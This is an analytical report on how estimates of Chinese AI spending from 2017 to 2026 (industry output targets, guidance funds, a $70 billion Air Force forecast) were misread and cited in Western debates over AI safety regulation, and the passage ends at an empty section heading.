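# Reported Chinese AI spending and Western AI safety policy, 2017 to 2026

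## What a figure for Chinese AI spending can measure

In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make China the world's main center of artificial intelligence (AI) innovation by 2030. Politicians, military officers and companies in the United States and Europe have since cited figures for Chinese AI spending, often to argue that their own side should develop AI faster and sometimes to argue against safety rules. The figures range from a few billion dollars to more than a trillion. Errors explain some of that range, and much of the rest arises because people use "Chinese AI spending" to mean at least six different quantities.

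### Six quantities under one name

Public AI R&D spending is government money for AI research and development. It excludes company spending, state purchases of company shares, and purchases of finished systems, which *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) puts at $5.6 billion a year. Chinese budget documents do not list AI separately, so any total is an estimate. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019) estimates a few billion dollars for 2018, and at most about $10 billion.

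Much larger numbers come from guidance funds, which are Chinese state-backed investment funds that put in some public money and try to raise much more from companies, banks and private investors. The funds buy stakes in businesses, which may spend only a fraction of the money on research. Acharya and Arnold therefore liken this capital to private equity investment in AI companies. They argue that anyone who counts it for China should also count venture capital for the United States, and they expected that comparison to favor the United States.

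Private investment is the money that venture capital and other private investors put into AI companies. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centered AI, puts American private investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion, 23 times China's, which implies roughly $12 billion for China. The report adds that the private figures probably understate China's total, because guidance funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms. That caveat is sound, but the $184 billion covers the years 2000 to 2023, an average of less than $8 billion a year. Even if three times that average were added to China's 2025 figure, the American figure would still be about eight times as large.

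Capital expenditure, or capex, is company spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and chips. Listed companies publish it every quarter, which makes it the best documented of the six. Caixin Global's *Chinese Cloud Firms' AI Spending to Trail US Peers* (2026) reports capex of 67.7 billion yuan ($10 billion) for Alibaba in the quarter ending in June 2026, compared with $44.9 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet. Capex figures include some spending that is not for AI and omit researchers' salaries.

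A bank that promises an industry 100 billion yuan of credit sets a ceiling on its lending. Companies may never draw the money, and they must repay with interest whatever they draw.

The last quantity is output rather than spending. The Chinese government sets output targets for what it calls the core AI industry, meaning the AI sector proper. These targets are what the government hopes companies will produce, regardless of how much anyone invests in them.

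State bank credit, guidance fund capital and company capital spending overlap. A state bank can lend to a company that a guidance fund partly owns, and the company can spend both the loan and the fund's investment on one data center. Adding the three figures together would count the same yuan twice.

Confusion about when money is spent causes as much trouble as confusion about what it is spent on. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported a Chinese plan to spend 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centers over five years. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) traced the number to a January 2025 press conference, where officials had projected that much total investment. This averages about $60 billion a year, while the largest American cloud companies expected to spend $760 billion in 2026.

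### How a guidance fund works

*Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) describes how these funds usually work. A ministry, province or city creates a fund and announces a fundraising target. It pays part of the target from its own budget and seeks the rest, typically 70 to 80 percent, from outside investors. A manager, the general partner, chooses the investments. The outside investors, as limited partners, share the gains or losses, though the government sponsor sometimes offers to absorb their losses to attract them.

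The fund may then buy into companies directly or pass its money to smaller funds that do so. Beraja and colleagues traced the money through up to four layers of ownership and found that 73 percent of it went through intermediate funds. Most funds plan to take up to ten years to spend their capital, according to Acharya and Arnold. Wang, in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, gives nominal horizons of 15 to 20 years, but adds that local officials, who change posts every three to five years, push for results sooner.

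The outside money, which Chinese officials call "social capital", often isn't private, though foreign readers easily take the term to mean that. In the first phase of the national semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, the Ministry of Finance held about 26 percent, an arm of the state development bank 23 percent and the state tobacco company 14 percent. No private investor took part. Li and Ban (2025), in *Financing Technological Innovation in China*, found no private investors in a national manufacturing fund set up in 2019 either. The public share of a guidance fund can therefore defensibly be put at a fifth to a third if only budget money counts, or sometimes at nearly the whole fund if money from state-owned companies and banks counts as well.

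A fund's size can also mean three different things. Target capital is what the fund hopes to raise, committed capital is what investors have promised, and paid-in capital is what they have handed over. Headlines tend to use target capital. For example, *Chinese Government-Backed Investment Funds* (2019), from the Washington think tank ITIF, ran under a headline about $1.7 trillion when the funds had raised $530 billion.

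The funds have continued to fall short of their targets. In early 2020 they had raised 4.76 trillion yuan against targets of 11 trillion, according to Luong and colleagues. Wei, Ang and Jia report in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* that by the end of 2021 only 26 percent of the funds had met their targets and only 34 percent had made even one investment. Those percentages make the funds look somewhat worse than they were, since 61 percent were still raising money and the study's commercial database misses some deals. But Wei and colleagues' interviews also point to lasting causes. A local leader gains credit for announcing a large fund, and a successor would rather start a new one than rescue it. The best private investors can raise money without the state and dislike its conditions. Poorer provinces have few companies worth backing.

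Wang reports that 2,178 funds, including partnerships that build infrastructure, had 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.07 trillion) in committed capital at the end of 2024. Without those partnerships, the remaining 2,023 funds had commitments of 6.44 trillion yuan, or 62 percent of their 10.39 trillion yuan target. The amount investors had actually paid in would be lower.

Other counts for the same year differ widely. Li and Ban cite a target of 13 trillion yuan in August 2024. *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金 擘画行业高质量发展蓝图*, a Chinese newspaper report (Yang, 2025), gives about 4.5 trillion yuan under management in June 2024. A speaker could have cited a source for 4.5, 7.7 or 13 trillion yuan when describing roughly the same two thousand funds.

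None of these totals is for AI alone. Beraja and colleagues attribute 23 percent of the funds' investment to AI firms, which they define broadly as companies whose registered line of business includes a term such as "big data", "automation" or "robotics". Stanford HAI's $184 billion figure comes from their paper. They also put the funds' total capital at $912 billion. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the paper from the Stanford research center SCCEI, presents that capital as money already invested. The paper's introduction makes this mistake easy by using the same verb. But $184 billion is 23 percent of $800 billion, not of $912 billion, so the amount invested must differ from the total capital.

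### From a target to a year's public money

In a hypothetical example, a province announces a technology fund with a target of 100 billion yuan, about $14 billion. The example uses the average percentages given above for commitments and for AI, and the middle of the usual range for the public share.

| Step | Assumption | Billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Announced target | | 100 |
| Committed capital | 62 percent of target | 62 |
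| Money from public budgets | 25 percent of commitments | 15.5 |
| Public money per year | spread evenly over ten years | 1.55 |
| Public money for AI per year | 23 percent of investment | 0.36 |

The result is about $50 million a year, less than half a percent of the headline figure. The assumptions are debatable, and other choices give larger sums. Auditors in Shandong province found that government and provincial state-owned companies had supplied about 80 percent of the capital in four funds, and counting that share as public raises the yearly sum to 1.1 billion yuan. If the fund invests only in AI, the sum is about 5 billion yuan. If it also spends a fifth of its capital each year, as the Big Fund did, the sum is nearly 10 billion yuan, about a tenth of the announced figure. The calculation also assumes that investors pay everything they promised and that managers find investments for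 it, and Luong and colleagues document frequent failures on both counts.

Acharya and Arnold did a similar calculation with real funds. They took 48 that seemed relevant to AI, with combined targets of $628 billion, and estimated that these had put between $2 billion and $8 billion into AI-related business in 2018. They called even that range generous. In 2024, guidance funds across all industries committed 229.9 billion yuan to other funds, according to the Chinese technology news site Laoyaoba. That figure excludes direct investments, but it equals only about 2 percent of all guidance funds' combined target.

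### The argument the figures serve

Safety policy means rules and institutions meant to reduce serious harm from AI: requirements to test AI systems, liability for damage, limits on military use, government safety institutes and international agreements. Acceleration means policy meant to speed up AI development through funding, faster permits or lighter rules. The two can conflict, but a government can also pursue both, for example by increasing its research budget without weakening testing requirements.

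Spending figures bear on safety policy through an argument that, set out in full, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. China spends more on AI than its rivals do, or soon will.
2. Spending buys capability, so China will take the lead.
3. Losing the lead to China would be dangerous.
4. Safety rules slow down the developers who must obey them.
5. Therefore the rules should be lighter.

A wrong figure weakens only the first premise, and may not weaken it much, since a speaker who has overstated public R&D tenfold might still find support in companies' capital spending. The other premises need separate evidence.

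Spending alone has not been a reliable guide to AI capability. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) rates China level with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models, though behind them in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. Yet Rhodium estimates that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centers as Chinese companies did in 2025, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. If capability rose in proportion to spending, the models would not be level. This equally weakens the case for alarm at a large Chinese budget and for American comfort in a small one.

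Whether losing a lead is dangerous depends on the kind of lead. Falling a few months behind in commercial chatbots is less dangerous than falling behind in weapons. People who think the technology itself is the main hazard may reject the premise that a lead makes a country safer, because a race in which developers skip testing leaves both countries less safe, whoever is ahead.

The fourth premise holds for some rules but not others. A mandatory test before release can delay a product, but a government institute that studies AI risks need not delay anyone. Neither side loses its position under an international agreement that China also keeps.

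Even if all four premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion. The lost speed must also matter more than the harm the rules would prevent, and a government worried about a spending gap could instead fund research or approve power lines faster. *The Big AI State* (Chen, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has told agencies to weaken environmental protections and permitting requirements so that companies can build data centers, and has also tried to block state and local regulation of AI. Overriding state laws with a federal law or order is called preemption, and it affects safety policy whenever those laws include safety rules. The administration's stated aim is "unchallenged global technological dominance". A government with that aim can want lighter rules even if it believes it is far ahead, so its position doesn't have to rest on the first premise.

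### Testing a figure

Judging the part a figure played requires knowing where it came from, what it measured, what the best later estimate is, who cited it and why, and what governments or legislatures decided about AI safety at the time.

The first three establish whether the figure was right. The fourth shows whether anyone used it against safety policy rather than to ask for a bigger research budget. Influence is the hardest to establish. A legislator may quote an inflated number and then vote against a testing bill, but company lobbying, party loyalty or a general dislike of regulation could have produced the same vote. Evidence of influence would be a vote or a text that changed after the figure appeared, or a participant's account of why it changed.

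## The $150 billion industry target that was reported as spending, 2017 to 2020

On July 20, 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, including a target for the size of the AI industry at each stage. The 2030 target was 1 trillion yuan, then just under $150 billion. Within a day, an American news site reported that China would bet that sum on AI.

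### What the plan set out

DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives two targets for each stage, one for the core AI industry and one for the related industries that AI was supposed to stimulate.

| Year | Core AI industry, more than | Approximate value in 2017 dollars | Related industries, more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 150 billion yuan | $22 billion | 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | 400 billion yuan | $60 billion | 5 trillion yuan |
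| 2030 | 1 trillion yuan | $150 billion | 10 trillion yuan |

The translators use the word "scale" for what all six numbers measure. In Chinese industrial plans this normally means a year's output or sales, and the Chinese business press immediately read it that way. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) reported on July 21 that the government wanted the industry to earn more than 1 trillion yuan in annual revenue by 2030. To meet that target, Chinese AI companies would have to sell that much in goods and services in one year. The money would come from their customers. Some of those customers would be state agencies, but the target did not depend on how many.

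The targets are easy to mix up because 150 billion is both the 2020 target in yuan and the 2030 target in dollars. One trillion yuan also appears twice, as the 2020 target for related industries and the 2030 target for the core industry.

The plan covers funding in a separate section, which gives no amounts. It calls for officials to make full use of money they already have and describes a system "guided by the financial administration and dominated by the market". Government budgets would support basic research, shared technologies and demonstration projects. Angel investors, venture funds and "social capital", a term that often covers state-owned companies and banks, would supply much of the rest.

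An industry of that size would also do its own research. The American semiconductor industry offers a rough and generous estimate of how much. Its trade association told a House hearing in September 2018 that chip companies spent 18.7 percent of their revenue on R&D, the second-highest rate of any American industry, according to the House Subcommittee on Information Technology's *Countering China* (2018). At that rate, Chinese AI companies with sales of 1 trillion yuan would spend 187 billion yuan, or about $28 billion, on research in 2030. That is less than a fifth of the headline figure, and most of it would be the companies' own money.

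Chinese sources put the core AI industry's output above 900 billion yuan in 2024, more than double the target for 2025 and 90 percent of the target for 2030. The count uses a broad definition of AI, so it is weak evidence of technical progress. Output can also far exceed investment, as the 900 billion yuan is worth about $125 billion, roughly ten times the private investment in Chinese AI companies that Stanford HAI's figures imply for 2025.

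The plan also called for China to have its first AI laws and some ability to assess the security of AI systems by 2025. It proposed supervising AI from the design of algorithms to their use, and testing AI products and certifying their safety. It was uncertain how strictly officials would enforce any of this, but anyone who cited the plan as a reason for the United States to avoid AI rules was citing a document that promised such rules in China.

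### How a target became a bet

*China thinks it can build better AI than Google* (Pachal, 2017), a Mashable article, opened by saying that China was "willing to bet $150 billion" on AI, and its headline added "by spending tons of money". Yet the second paragraph correctly described a domestic industry worth $150 billion by 2030. Pachal later compared the figure with the $5 billion or more that venture capitalists had put into AI startups in 2016, although the first is hoped-for sales and the second is actual investment.

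The confusion may have come from a report of planned government spending that appeared alongside the target. Two academics who had advised the Chinese government told the New York Times that it was preparing a multibillion-dollar national program to fund AI startups, research and "moonshot" projects. Data Center Dynamics' *China announces major AI plans hopes to become world leader by 2030* reported this just after the $150 billion industry target. It distinguished the two, but a hurried reader could easily mistake the $150 billion for the program's budget. This explanation is a guess, since Pachal gave no source for the bet.

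How much a reader overestimated the spending depends on the period they had in mind. Spread over the 13 years to 2030, $150 billion is about $11.5 billion a year. That is not far above Acharya and Arnold's upper limit of $10 billion for public AI R&D in 2018, but well above the few billion they thought more likely. A reader who took the $150 billion for an annual budget would have overestimated the spending at least fifteenfold.

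Pachal cited the number but questioned whether the United States needed a government push at all, given how much its technology companies were already investing. Pachal also predicted that China would remain a leading AI country but not come first.

### The figure in Congress

Adam Segal, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, described the target correctly in testimony to a House committee in December 2017, giving both the 2025 and 2030 figures as what the industry would be worth (Segal 2017). He also listed three Chinese advantages in AI: large data sets, government support, and "a permissive regulatory environment with very little concern for privacy". The third comes close to an argument that American rules would be a handicap, but that argument doesn't depend on the $150 billion figure.

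The February 2018 New York Times article *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent* also gave the $150 billion as the size of an industry. It used the Chinese plan to criticize the Trump administration for having no plan of its own. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, replied that AI had been a priority "since Day 1" and that the agencies did most of the policy work.

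By the summer of 2018, the misreading was common enough that an expert corrected it in testimony to Congress. Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was one of the plan's four translators. In *China's Threat to American Government and Private Sector Research and Innovation Leadership*, written for the House intelligence committee, Kania (2018) noted that the Chinese government "has not committed to spending $150 billion on AI", although people often claimed that it had. The same footnote said that a precise estimate of the real funding was difficult because it would have to combine central and local budgets, guidance funds, research programs and bodies such as China's national science foundation.

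Kania did not think the real sums were small. In the main text of the testimony, she refers to "billions in state funding" and treats China as a serious competitor whose rise called for the United States to invest more in its own research. In two other footnotes, she objects to calling the competition a race or an arms race.

The footnote does not identify anyone who had made the claim. Segal and Kania, who both raised the figure before House committees, described it correctly. So there is good evidence that the misreading circulated, but very little that it influenced a legislator.

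A different number used in Congress that year may have been related to it. Maria Zuber chaired the National Science Board, which helps oversee the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic research outside medicine. At a House hearing on the NSF's 2019 budget, Zuber said that China's planned investment in AI over five years was a hundred times what "the U.S." had invested in 2016. FedScoop's *NSF and congressional leaders fret declining R&D budget* reported the remark but gives no basis for the comparison.

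The claim compares five years of Chinese spending with one year of American spending, so the annual ratio is twenty to one. It is also plausible only if "the U.S." means the federal government. American venture capitalists alone put more than $5 billion into AI startups in 2016, by Pachal's account, and a hundred times that would be over $500 billion. The Obama White House estimated unclassified federal AI research at about $1.1 billion in 2015. A hundred times that is $110 billion, or $22 billion a year, which is more than twice Acharya and Arnold's upper limit for 2018. The $110 billion total is close enough to $150 billion to suggest that the claim came from the industry target in some way, but the report of the hearing doesn't confirm this.

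The NSF had rejected $3.92 billion worth of proposals that its reviewers had rated very good or excellent. Zuber wanted Congress to know how much strong research a flat budget left unfunded, a purpose unrelated to AI regulation.

### The House paper of September 2018

Two months after Kania's testimony, a House subcommittee published a paper that gave rise to a second mistaken claim, that China would overtake the United States in AI research spending by the end of the year. *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018) summarized a series of hearings on AI held that year. Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, chaired the subcommittee on information technology, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, was its senior minority member.

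The claim began with a one-sentence forecast in February from the National Science Board (2018), which expected China to pass the United States in R&D investment by the end of that year if trends continued. The forecast covered research in every field, whether governments, companies or universities paid for it, and AI was a small part of that total. A chart beneath the sentence extended a straight line through each country's past spending to make the forecast. It also valued each country's money by what it could buy at home, which makes Chinese spending look larger than it does at market exchange rates. The forecast was wrong even for total R&D, since the United States was still ahead in 2019.

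Hurd and Kelly quoted the forecast accurately and reprinted the chart. They also correctly noted that American R&D was $497 billion in 2015 and that Chinese R&D had grown by 200 percent since 2000. On the next page, however, they carelessly wrote that the chart "shows China's rapidly growing investment in AI". The chart was a forecast for all research and had no separate figures for AI.

The Next Web's *China will outspend US on AI research by end of 2018* (2018) reported that without drastic changes China would pass the United States in "AI R&D spending this year", then narrowed the comparison again, to federal AI spending. Roll Call's *China Will Close Artificial Intelligence Gap by End of 2018, Lawmakers Warn* (2018) referred to AI in its headline, but its text correctly described research in general. A week later BigDATAwire's *Filling Policy Void, U.S. AI Report Outlines Stakes* (2018)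 wrongly described the American figure of $497 billion as federal investment. Zuber had put federal R&D for 2015 at $120 billion, so the error overstated federal spending about fourfold.

At the hearing on China the day after the paper came out, Kelly, at least, correctly described the forecast as covering "total research spending". Kelly said that China would pass the United States by the end of the year, but had said a few minutes earlier that it would happen the following year. Kelly also called for more research money and better science education, and attacked the Trump administration's tariffs and its restrictions on skilled immigrants.

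The paper mainly recommended a steady increase in federal R&D spending. Much of the support for this came from companies. An Nvidia executive had told the subcommittee that U.S. government funding for research was flat while other governments were raising theirs, and an Intel executive had said much the same. Hurd and Kelly also asked for open government data and for prize competitions to encourage new ideas.

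Hurd and Kelly were cautious about regulation. They advised the government to ask first whether existing rules covered a given risk, then whether those rules were adequate, and only then whether to change or add to them. They also wanted "a widely agreed upon standard for measuring the safety and security of AI" before any new regulation. No such standard existed, so this condition could have delayed new rules for years. But they also wanted the government to help create one, and named the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, as a natural leader. They asked agencies to update privacy rules where necessary and to make sure that outsiders could inspect any algorithm the government used for important decisions about people.

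They supported this caution with the precedent of the internet in the 1990s, when the Clinton administration had preferred private action to public regulation. They mentioned China in arguing for research funding and in warning that authoritarian governments would probably not restrain their use of autonomous weapons. Their advice on regulation did not depend on China's spending or on the misdescribed chart.

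### Allen's "tens of billions"

In February 2019 the Center for New American Security published Gregory Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, a widely read account of Chinese thinking on AI. Allen had attended four rounds of conferences and official meetings in China the year before. He wrote that total Chinese government spending on AI was not public but was "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars". As evidence, he wrote that at least two regional governments had each committed to investing 100 billion yuan, about $14.7 billion.

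Allen's notes trace the two commitments to press reports about AI funds in Shanghai and Tianjin. The headline on the Tianjin story, from May 2018, said that the city "plans" a fund. By July, Kania was telling Congress that Tianjin "has created" it, and by the following February Allen was describing a commitment to invest. All three were writing about the same announcement. (The headline and Kania put the fund at $16 billion because the yuan was stronger in the spring of 2018.)

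At face value the two pledges add up to about $29 billion, so "tens of billions" is fair as a total of what Chinese governments had announced, but it is a much weaker guide to what they would spend in a year. If both funds invested only in AI, they would supply about 3 billion yuan of public money a year, or less than half a billion dollars, at the average percentages from the worked example in the previous section. Counting money from state-owned companies as public, at the share auditors found in Shandong, would raise that to about $1.5 billion.

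Other regions also had funds, so these sums do not estimate the national total, but they show that two large pledges prove little. Acharya and Arnold concluded at the end of 2019 that China was not spending tens of billions a year on public AI R&D, which also counted against a separate estimate of $70 billion. Their conclusion does not strictly contradict Allen, who did not limit the claim to research. Allen also gave no period, so a reader who took the claim to mean annual spending would have been mistaken.

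Analysts who worked for the American government had similar doubts about the underlying figures. Colvin, Liu and colleagues wrote in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* that large announced plans had led Western analysts to compare Chinese and American spending, but that they themselves knew of no persuasive discussion of whether such comparisons were credible.

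Allen used the estimate to show how seriously China's leaders took AI, and concluded that the United States would need "funding, focus, and a willingness" to make large changes if it wanted to lead. This was an argument for acceleration, but the paper also gave some grounds for negotiation. Chinese officials had told Allen they worried about an AI arms race, and Fu Ying, a senior legislator and former diplomat, had called publicly for cooperation to prevent the threat from AI. Allen was wary of taking these statements at face value. At the United Nations in April 2018, China had supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons while defining them so narrowly that the ban would have had almost no effect.

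### The 2019 order and the 2020 guidance

On February 11, 2019, five days after Allen's paper appeared, President Trump signed an executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI. The order directed agencies to prioritize AI in their research budgets but provided no new money. It cited the need to protect American technology from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations" and to "reduce barriers to the safe testing and deployment of AI technologies". It also directed NIST to plan the government's part in developing technical standards for reliable and trustworthy AI, much as Hurd and Kelly had proposed.

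The order left regulation to the White House budget office, which published draft guidance in January 2020 and a final version that November. The office told agencies to avoid actions that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth". It also warned them against a precautionary approach that would hold AI to an "impossibly high standard" and endanger America's global leadership. It said agencies should consider safety, fairness and public trust, but should also weigh an AI system's benefits and compare its risks with those of whatever it replaced. Agencies could in some circumstances use federal authority against inconsistent or burdensome state laws, an early and modest form of the preemption that the second Trump administration later pursued much harder.

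Both documents therefore connect light regulation with international competition, but neither names China or gives a figure for Chinese spending. The second sentence of the 2019 order calls the United States the world leader in AI research and deployment, the opposite of what the inflated figures suggested. The administration wanted lighter rules to keep the lead it believed it had.

Alarm about Chinese money may have helped prompt an AI order in the first place. Press coverage of the Chinese plan had embarrassed the White House. But the preference for fewer rules was older than the plan. In January 2017, almost six months before the State Council published its targets, Trump had ordered agencies to find two existing regulations to repeal for every new one they proposed.

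## The $70 billion estimate of 2018 and the attempts to check it

In July 2018, Kania told a House committee that China had not committed $150 billion to AI. That same month, Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, the U.S. Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, gave a new figure for Chinese spending. At a breakfast event in Washington on July 26, Jamieson put China's "total spending" on AI systems at $12 billion for 2017 and forecast at least $70 billion by 2020, which implied growth of about 80 percent a year. The Air Force did not publish a method for either number.

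### The speech and its use

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Jamieson offered the estimates to put China's 2030 target "into perspective". She described that target as a domestic industry "boasting" $150 billion "in cash", which was close to the misreading that Kania had just corrected, and called China's vision "a true moonshot". But her own forecast would make the target modest. A country's spending on AI systems roughly equals what the sellers of those systems earn there, so if Chinese spending reached $70 billion in 2020, growth of only 8 percent a year would bring it to $150 billion by 2030. The Chinese government's own target for the core AI industry in 2020 was about $22 billion, less than a third of what Jamieson expected.

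Jamieson wanted the Air Force to adopt AI faster. "Go compare what we're spending to what China is spending," she told the audience (Pawlyk, 2018, *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence*). She hoped AI would sort the millions of readings from Air Force sensors so that analysts could decide sooner, and she wanted to keep a human in the loop. Nothing in the reports of the speech suggests that she objected to a safety rule. For comparison, Pawlyk cited the research firm Govini, which estimated that the Pentagon had spent $7.4 billion on emerging technologies in fiscal 2017, about a third of it on AI. That third would be about $2.4 billion, but Pawlyk also wrote that the Pentagon was spending "hundreds of millions".

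In July 2019 Dan Wood, an Army officer, and Bradley Bowman, of the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, used the forecast without naming Jamieson. In *America is in an AI fight for its life*, published in The Hill, they wrote that by one estimate China's spending on AI would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. "In contrast", the Pentagon planned to invest about $4 billion in AI research and development in fiscal 2020. They compared all purchases of AI systems in China, by any buyer, with the research budget of one American department. They also warned that Beijing's budget numbers were "notoriously opaque and unreliable", which suggests that they took the $70 billion for government money.

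Wood and Bowman wanted AI to inform every Pentagon budget request, weapons program and training plan. They complained that American companies could refuse defense work while Chinese companies could not. They argued for faster adoption of AI within the military but did not discuss testing, liability or limits on autonomous weapons.

The American half of their comparison was uncertain too. The $4 billion came from Bloomberg, whose analysts had gone through the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2020. Susanna Blume, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), put AI in the same request at $927 million, or about 0.13 percent of the department's proposed $718 billion. The defense budget has no line for AI, and the projects are spread across many programs, as Acquisition Talk's *CRS report on artificial intelligence China and acquisition* (2019) explained. Counting a whole drone program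 because the drone uses AI therefore gives a much larger total than counting only the software. Wood and Bowman chose Bloomberg's number, which weakened their case. With it the Chinese lead appeared to be about 17 to 1, and with Blume's it would have been 75 to 1.

Civilian agencies planned to spend nearly $1 billion more on AI research in fiscal 2020, which put total American federal spending on AI R&D between $2 billion and $5 billion.

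### The estimate of December 2019

Acharya and Arnold, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), began with the Chinese finance ministry's report on central and local government spending for 2018. The report lists 832.7 billion yuan ($120.7 billion) for science and technology but has no entry for AI. For each kind of research, they found a program whose projects they could inspect, worked out what share of its money went to AI, and applied that share to the whole category.

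The ministry listed 64.9 billion yuan for basic research. Acharya and Arnold inspected the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's largest funder of such work. They searched a database of its grants for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision" and found 1,268 grants worth $118 million, or 3.1 percent of the foundation's grant money for the year. In the foundation's own accounts for its main program, AI's share was 1.2 percent, or 3.2 percent with automation included. Acharya and Arnold settled on a range of 1 to 3 percent for AI. As a check, they searched Chinese academic papers from 2018 for the same terms and found them in 3.2 percent.

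Spending on applied research and experimental development came to 371.8 billion yuan. To estimate AI's share, Acharya and Arnold used the National Key R&D Programs, which fund work on practical problems in industry, transport and other fields. They read 40 calls for proposals that offered 13.6 billion yuan for 594 projects. On a strict test, a project counted only if its description mentioned AI, intelligent systems or a related method, and 22 projects passed. A generous test also counted anything "smart", autonomous or robotic, and 85 passed. These projects made up 3 and 13 percent of the money offered, respectively. Acharya and Arnold lowered the 13 percent to 10 because many of the extra projects were in robotics and infrastructure, where much of the money probably went on hardware.

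China does not publish a military research budget, but the finance ministry's detailed entries left 308.8 billion yuan of science and technology spending unexplained. To set an upper limit, Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of it was military, though they thought this highly unlikely. An earlier study of Chinese defense agencies had found that about 60 percent of such spending was R&D, so they put military R&D at up to 185 billion yuan. They had no evidence that the military favored AI more or less than civilian agencies did, so they used a wide range of 1 to 10 percent for AI's share.

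| Type of public R&D, 2018 | Total (billion yuan) | Share for AI | AI R&D (billion yuan) | AI R&D (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 | 1 to 3% | 0.65 to 2 | 0.09 to 0.29 |
| Applied research and development | 371.8 | 3 to 10% | 11 to 37 | 1.6 to 5.4 |
| Defense (presumed) | up to 185 | 1 to 10% | 1.8 to 19 | 0.3 to 2.7 |
| Total | | | 13.5 to 57.5 | 2.0 to 8.4 |

The weakest step is in the second row, which supplies most of the total. It uses calls worth 13.6 billion yuan to represent spending 27 times as large. Most of the calls date from 2019, and they gave no budget for individual projects, so Acharya and Arnold had to assume that every project within a program received the same amount. Actual defense spending could also be below the estimate's lower limit, because even that limit treats all the unexplained money as military.

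Acharya and Arnold rated their certainty as "low to moderate" for basic research, "low" for applied research and "very low" for defense and for the total, but they had "moderate to high" confidence in ruling out much larger sums. These ratings are compatible, because a range can be unreliable in its details and still exclude a number far outside it. Keeping the 13 percent from the generous test would have raised the upper limit only to about $10 billion. AI would have to account for more than a fifth of all the research money in the table to reach even $20 billion, and more than three quarters to reach $70 billion, yet China was also paying for research on aircraft, medicine, energy and much else. Officials are also unlikely to have been hiding research on that scale, since the government was pressing for higher R&D spending and they had more reason to exaggerate it.

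Acharya and Arnold excluded guidance funds from this total and estimated them separately at $2 billion to $8 billion. That estimate assumed that the 48 funds relevant to AI had raised a third of their targets, invested a fifth of that money in 2018, and put 5 to 20 percent of the investment into AI businesses. Adding the upper limits of the two estimates, which mixes research with share purchases, gives only about $16 billion.

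On these figures, China's public spending on AI research was of the same order as America's. The Chinese range of $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion covers almost all of the American range, and both are too wide to show which government spent more.

### What the correction did and did not correct

None of this showed that Jamieson was wrong. She had spoken of total spending on AI systems, which would include a bank's fraud-detection software and a city's face-recognition cameras, while Acharya and Arnold had estimated what the state paid for research. A country could spend $70 billion on AI systems while its government spent $5 billion on AI research.

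They knew this, and wrote in an endnote that Jamieson had referred neither to R&D nor to public money. They added that commentators often confused the $70 billion with public R&D, citing Wood and Bowman's article as an example. But in the summary of their paper they rejected the idea that China's government was investing tens of billions a year in AI R&D, "as some have suggested", and in the endnote to that phrase they named Jamieson as the most prominent case. Anyone who read only the summary would have concluded that they had refuted her.

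Some journalists who reported the correction repeated the confusion that had prompted it. Computing's *China is not dramatically outspending the US government on AI research* described Jamieson as talking about tens of billions for AI research. MIT Technology Review called the $70 billion a projection of what the Chinese government would spend.

The market for AI systems is a fairer test of Jamieson's figure, which looks badly wrong by comparison. The market research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur put China's AI market in 2020 at $6.27 billion, according to China Daily's *China to become major impetus to global AI market growth*. Jamieson had forecast eleven times as much. Inspur sells equipment to that market and had little reason to understate it. IDC's *Worldwide Spending on Artificial Intelligence Is Expected to Double in Four Years* (2020) forecast global spending of $50.1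 billion in 2020, less than Jamieson had forecast for China alone.

Her starting figure has the same problem. IDC (2017) estimated that the United States accounted for nearly 80 percent of world spending on AI systems in 2017, which left about $2.5 billion for everyone else. Europe, the Middle East and Africa together came second, ahead of Asia and the Pacific, which can therefore have spent at most about $1.2 billion, a tenth of what Jamieson gave for China. IDC's definition may be too narrow and may miss systems that Chinese internet companies built for their own use. The Chinese government had set a 2020 target of 1 trillion yuan for the industries that AI was supposed to stimulate, and counting those industries would produce a number above $70 billion. But most of that would be sales of cars, appliances and other goods with some AI in them, which an audience would hardly call spending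 on AI systems.

IDC estimated world spending in 2017 at $12.0 billion, the same number that Jamieson gave for China. The $70 billion also matches a forecast that seems to have been for the world. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Where Merrill Lynch Sees AI and Robot Stocks Going From Here* (2017) reported that in June 2017 Merrill Lynch forecast a $70 billion market for AI-based analytics by 2020. Perhaps someone preparing the speech mistook world figures for Chinese ones, but there is no direct evidence of this, and it would require the same mistake with two forecasts from different firms. Air Force intelligence may equally have had its own source that it could not disclose.

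### A count of $138 million

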